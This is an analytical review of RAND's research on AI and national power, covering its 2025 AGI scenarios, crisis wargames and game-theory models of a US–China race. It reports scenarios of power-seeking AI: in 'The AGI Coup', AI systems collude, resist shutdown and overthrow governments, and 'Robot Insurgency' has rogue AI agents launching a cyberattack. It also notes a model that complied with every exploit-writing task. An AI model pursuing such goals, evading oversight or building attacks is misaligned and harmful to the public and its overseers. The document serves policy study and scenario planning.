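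Safeguards offer limited protection here, because users who host a model themselves can remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to turn software flaws into working attacks. It was much less skilled at such work than the best American models, scoring 21 per cent on the full test against 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The average lag may therefore understate how long the most dangerous skills take to spread.

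*AI, Geopolitics, and National Security*, a 2026 book chapter, argues that capabilities spread quickly through commercial platforms and open-source software, while chokepoints still limit who can develop frontier models. This fits most of the evidence here. On this view, the RAND paper was wrong that AI lacks chokepoints but right that denial can't be the whole policy. Chip controls can affect who builds a dangerous capability first, but they have not stopped others from getting something similar within a year. That delay is worth having if governments use it to prepare, so denial and resilience are complements more than alternatives.

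### What the four recommendations would require

The authors first recommend resilience, with biosecurity at the top of the list, followed by cybersecurity, the protection of democratic institutions and emergency response. They suggest building new capabilities or expanding bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but don't estimate the costs.

A case from cybersecurity shows how demanding this is. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, but the bottleneck is clearly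 the work that follows discovery. AI can find a flaw quickly, but someone must then confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, and many maintainers are volunteers. A government that wanted resilience would have to pay for much of this work. Biosecurity would be harder still, because human bodies can't be updated like software.

The second recommendation is to look beyond traditional regulation, for example to public data sets, prizes for beneficial uses, clear liability rules and required assessments. Governments could also buy "a seat at the table" by offering companies economic incentives. Liability rules and assessments don't depend on controlling any input, so the dispute over chokepoints doesn't affect them. Public data sets look less useful than they did, because computing is now the scarcer input for anyone outside the largest firms. The incentives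 would have to be very large to influence companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

"AI and Geopolitics" argues in its third recommendation for continued support for innovation, because the next breakthrough could come from smaller models with new architectures. It infers that "modest resources" for universities could produce significant improvements.

The largest change since then was the arrival of reasoning models. Since they appeared, Epoch's measure of the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. This partly supports the belief, because the advance came from a new method and one of the first two reasoning models, o1-mini, was deliberately small. But developers changed how they trained the models and how long they let them work on an answer more than they changed the architecture. The method also came from OpenAI, not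 a university.

Scale still matters, but it isn't the only factor. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Z.ai designed its delayed model with about 3 trillion, so Chinese companies were trying to catch up through scale as well as efficiency. But by Epoch's rough estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 used about an eighth of the computation of xAI's Grok 4, and it scored higher. There is still a case for funding academics. Sastry and colleagues note that inventing the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, took no more data or compute than researchers already had. However, its inventors worked at Google, and a university with a similar idea today would need a company's computers to show that it works at full scale.

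The last recommendation is that governments work with companies on forecasting tools, war games and plans for AI-enabled catastrophes. Governments have come closest to following this one, at least in testing. CAISI is now the American industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research, according to NIST, its parent agency. In July 2026 it worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. The assessment used a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and CAISI warned that its estimate was less certain than those for other models. Officials can learn roughly what a model can do from such a test, but not who will use it or how to respond when someone does, which is the planning that Pavel and colleagues had in mind.

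## What did RAND's later work on AGI keep, change and add?

RAND returned to AI and national power in two efforts. Pavel and three of his 2023 co-authors wrote the 2025 report with three new co-authors. Other researchers started the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which moved from scenarios to crisis exercises and mathematical models.

### Direct descent and parallel work

Pavel and colleagues never cite their 2023 paper in the 2025 report, although the report looks like a sequel and cites other RAND work from 1993, 2018 and 2025. The shared document number is weaker evidence than it seems that the report grew out of the paper, because RAND used the same number for *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, who worked on neither publication.

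The interview script at the back of the 2025 report is better evidence. Interviewers asked experts what would happen if private companies led AI development while the US government struggled to understand or influence it, and what would happen if the government took over, for instance by nationalising compute. These are the first two scenarios in the 2023 paper. The script has no such question about a Chinese breakthrough or a worldwide consortium.

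The Initiative had different leaders. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that it launched in December 2023, a month after the 2023 paper came out, to answer one question: how should the US government respond to the potential emergence of AGI? It has since become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, in the Global and Emerging Risks division. The 2025 report came from another centre in that division. The two groups seldom cite each other, but Gregory Smith co-wrote the 2023 paper, the 2025 report and at least three of the Initiative's reports on its exercises.

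### The 2025 report: from four futures to eight

Pavel and colleagues took inspiration from assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers described in a 1993 guide. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, asks which could fail, and picks signposts that would show one failing. For example, a plan built on chip controls assumes that advanced AI will keep needing large numbers of scarce chips. A strong model trained on very few chips would be a signpost that this assumption was failing.

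The 2025 report applies the method to imagined futures instead of plans. It describes each scenario briefly, then lists the assumptions the scenario depends on. This partly makes up for the 2023 paper's lack of warning signs, although readers still have to turn the assumptions into warning signs themselves.

The report also explains much more clearly what the experts contributed. The team reviewed the literature, drafted some scenarios and tested them in 26 confidential interviews of about an hour each. These drafts were cruder than the final scenarios and were sorted by whether governance "wins" or "loses". The interviewees repeatedly raised centralisation, the degree to which one actor or a small coalition, rather than many actors, controls AGI development. They also disliked treating the outcome as a simple American win or loss. Pavel and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios around those two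 points.

The final framework has two axes, centralisation and who gains power. Power could go to the United States, its adversaries, neither side, or nobody because development halts. The table lists the eight resulting combinations. Its last column is an interpretation, since the 2025 report does not compare itself with the 2023 paper.

| Scenario | AGI development | Who gains power | Nearest 2023 scenario |
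|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Decentralised | United States | U.S. Companies Lead the Way |
| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | US adversaries | — |
| The Wild Frontier | Decentralised | Neither side | — |
| The Corked Bottle | Decentralised | Nobody (halted) | — |
| The New '90s | Centralised | United States | U.S. Government Takeover |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralised | China | Chinese Surprise |
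| The AGI Coup | Centralised | Neither side | — |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralised | Nobody (halted) | — |

The later scenarios match the earlier ones only loosely. In *The New '90s*, Washington takes direct control of AI development, as in the old takeover scenario, but works closely with the companies. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, China wins by spreading AGI through its economy and government, without any surprise breakthrough. This is closer to the 2023 paper's account of China as an adopter than to *Chinese Surprise*. It also includes a kind of mechanism that the earlier scenarios lacked. Dictators get bad advice because subordinates fear them, and a loyal, truthful AGI might not have that problem.

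RAND's later work has no real equivalent of the consortium in the 2023 paper. The closest is a coalition of democracies that works to keep chips and data away from China. Some interviewees still wanted a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Others thought it could not work and preferred permanent leadership by the United States and trusted partners.

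#### Three of the new futures

In *The Wild Frontier*, states lose control of both the chips and the models. Models might spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI turns out to be cheap. Governments, companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own ends. Having to deal with cyberattacks, sudden automation and hostile states at the same time weakens the United States. No scenario in the 2023 paper covered this kind of diffusion.

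*The AGI Coup* covers the other missing idea, AI as an actor in its own right. Companies race to put AGI into chip design, software engineering and military work. The systems acquire goals their developers didn't intend, cooperate with one another and become so essential that people who notice the problem can't switch them off. Pavel and colleagues say this requires AI systems that seek power, human oversight that fails, effective collusion among the systems, and the ability to overthrow governments. They cite some research on the first three, including studies of people deferring to automated judgements, but none on the last, and they don't attempt to say how a coup would happen. The scenario also doesn't fit neatly in the "one actor" row, because several companies compete until the systems unite.

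In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, China comes to believe that the American lead will soon be permanent and that being denied advanced chips is strangling its economy. It takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare China to Japan in 1941, whose leaders preferred war to decline. They acknowledge that China, unlike pre-war Japan, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which are both reasons for caution. The scenario ends before any war, so it doesn't show AI development halting.

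*The Corked Bottle* has the same weakness. After an AI accident damages critical infrastructure, the United States and China sign a treaty with inspections of data centres. Both then cheat, so development slows but doesn't stop. Neither scenario does much to explain how a halt could last.

#### China, export controls and the report's limits

Nearly all the interviewees ranked China second in AI, citing its many developers, large technology companies and state support. The report calls China the "pacing threat", a Pentagon term for the rival against which the United States measures itself. Their view is compatible with the 2023 consensus that China was unlikely to make a major new advance, but it puts more emphasis on China's strengths. The interviewees disagreed about which policies would widen the American lead.

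The change on export controls is larger. The 2023 paper said that AI lacks chokepoints, whereas Pavel and colleagues later treat the effectiveness of controls as an assumption that may or may not hold. Attempts to deny AI inputs to rivals help the United States in *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* and *The New '90s*, fail in *Cold War 2* and *The Wild Frontier*, and help to provoke China in *Mushroom Cloud Computing*. Tightening controls in the hope of a new 1990s would therefore also raise the risk of war, a trade-off the 2023 paper never considered.

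The authors acknowledge several limits. They chose extreme outcomes over likely ones, arguing that even a small chance of enormous harm can justify preparation. They interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have overrated technical factors. They also assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. It is harder to defend the report's omission of the experts' answers when interviewers asked which future was most likely and which was most desirable. Even a rough count from the 26 people interviewed would have helped readers decide which scenarios to prepare for first.

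RAND deliberately attached no policy recommendations to the scenarios in its later work on AGI, but the conclusion lists three implications: keeping American leadership in research and talent, building alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and developing safety protocols. It omits resilience, the 2023 paper's first recommendation.

### From futures to decisions

The Initiative began with the problems a government would have to handle, whichever future arrived. In February 2025, Mitre and Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which identified these:

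- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage
- broader shifts in the economic and military sources of national power
- weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people without expert training
- artificial entities that act with their own agency
- instability among states during the race to AGI and afterwards

The second problem is the subject of the 2023 paper, and the fourth is the same as its "geopolitical actor." A list of problems is less vivid than a set of scenarios but easier to use, because an official can assign each problem to somebody.

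The Initiative also doubted that officials would settle these matters in advance. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans, although officials had seen many of the underlying trends. If AI policy also develops through crises, rehearsing for them may be more useful than describing distant futures.

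#### The "Day After AGI" exercises

Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the president's senior national security officials, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players face a crisis in two turns and must recommend a response. Predd and colleagues kept the format short so they could repeat it with many groups. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios around the time the first results came out. RAND's web page for the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now refers to hundreds.

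The first published results, in October 2025, came from six runs of *Two Moonshots*. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The players therefore face a version of *Chinese Surprise* and a successful American company at the same time.

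According to Predd and colleagues, the players' first difficulty was judging whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to work out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Their advice depended heavily on their view of that advantage. Players who expected it to be large favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Many also suggested helping American laboratories through investment, looser energy rules or access to government data, some of it classified.

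RAND ran *Robot Insurgency* four times. Players first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learn about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. Predd and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many doubted that the government could do much once the agents had spread, and they asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan written beforehand. In effect, they reached the 2023 paper's advice on resilience and made it more specific. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported on a third set of exercises, about an AI-generated virus, which involved 119 participants in ten runs.

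These exercises are good evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis and which tools they would lack. They don't reliably show which response would work, because the scenario ends before the consequences of a response appear. The researchers said they needed many more runs before judging which policies were best.

#### Modelling the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950.

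In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which makes development less safe. Exactly one of them will get AGI first. The winner receives a benefit *A* and the other a benefit *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c* from dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

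Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, but invented numbers make the logic easier to see. The table shows the expected payoffs with a small and a large shared harm when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is a quarter.

| Choices | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for its rival | 50 for that country, 10 for its rival |
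| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a harm of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 50 when they could have had 60, which is the prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 instead of 60, so mutual restraint is stable. Before counting the harm, the expected gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which equals 20 here. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm, *c*, is below that gain, and a coordination game, in which either both countries hold back or both race, when *c* is above it.

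Even with the larger harm, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do so too, because it would get 30 by accelerating and only 10 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared fear of AGI is not enough for cooperation and that each side also needs a way to verify what the other is doing. But this result depends on the assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no harm to the first's. If it added more than 20 in this example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

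They also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Cooperation is easier in this model if AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is less optimistic about cooperation. In his starting model, the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the fastest growth. The rivalry worsens when he repeats the game, or adds wonder weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

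Two RAND models differ on repetition, which is a reason to treat both as ways of exposing assumptions, much like the scenarios. A third view comes from a volume by Kreps and colleagues, which the Initiative commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. One of its essays proposes that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

#### Strategy without a finish line

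*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a shared goal for the opposing camps. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to coexist with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security order stable enough to give rivals time to build that coexistence. The argument develops the 2023 paper's remark that people will have to manage their relationships "with one or more AIs". Few would oppose either aim, but it is hard to decide what to give up for them when they conflict with winning.

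Two other RAND papers brought resilience back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries which cope better with ordinary AI accidents could build up a decisive competitive advantage. His argument gives governments a reason to want resilience even if denial works.

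### RAND's 2026 answers to the title question

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, gave the most direct answer to how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations in January 2026. He argues that success in the AI era is a social challenge and not strictly a technological one, according to the summary in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026). In an interview for RAND's podcast *Policy Minded* (2026), he compared Britain and France in the Industrial Revolution. He said French scientists were as inventive as British ones, but Britain had more private capital and better networks of engineers who could put inventions to use. Britain then spent decades on labour, environmental and political reforms that made industrial society tolerable.

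Mazarr builds on earlier RAND research that identified seven qualities of competitive societies, including national ambition, widely shared opportunity and a willingness to learn and adapt. AI could strengthen or weaken each of them. DeepSeek's success fed national pride in China, for example, but people who let AI do their thinking may lose ambition. He recommends five steps, including building AI expertise in government, teaching AI skills throughout society and supporting uses that widen opportunity.

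This fills in what the 2023 paper meant by nations that "harness and manage" AI. It is hard to test because historians already know which societies succeeded and can find qualities that seem to explain their success. Time is also a problem, since Britain's reforms took 50 to 75 years and Mazarr thinks people now have a couple of years to start working out the right answers. If AGI arrived quickly and gave its owner a wonder weapon, the contest could be over before social strengths had much effect.

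Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, look instead at what countries need from one another. They describe a "geopolitical AI stack", the layers of capability a state needs to turn AI into power and influence. Middle powers that seek more global influence may fall further behind because they lack too many of these layers, though CSET was more hopeful about them.

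The leading powers have a different problem. They depend on resources and partners abroad, and they must get their own societies to adopt AI and withstand the disruption it causes. Ahmed and Chorev therefore expect it to be very hard for these powers to turn an AI lead into dominance, and advise countries to manage their dependence instead of trying to escape it. If this is right, *The New '90s* is less plausible than it looks, because it assumes the United States can lead in AGI while relying far less on other countries.
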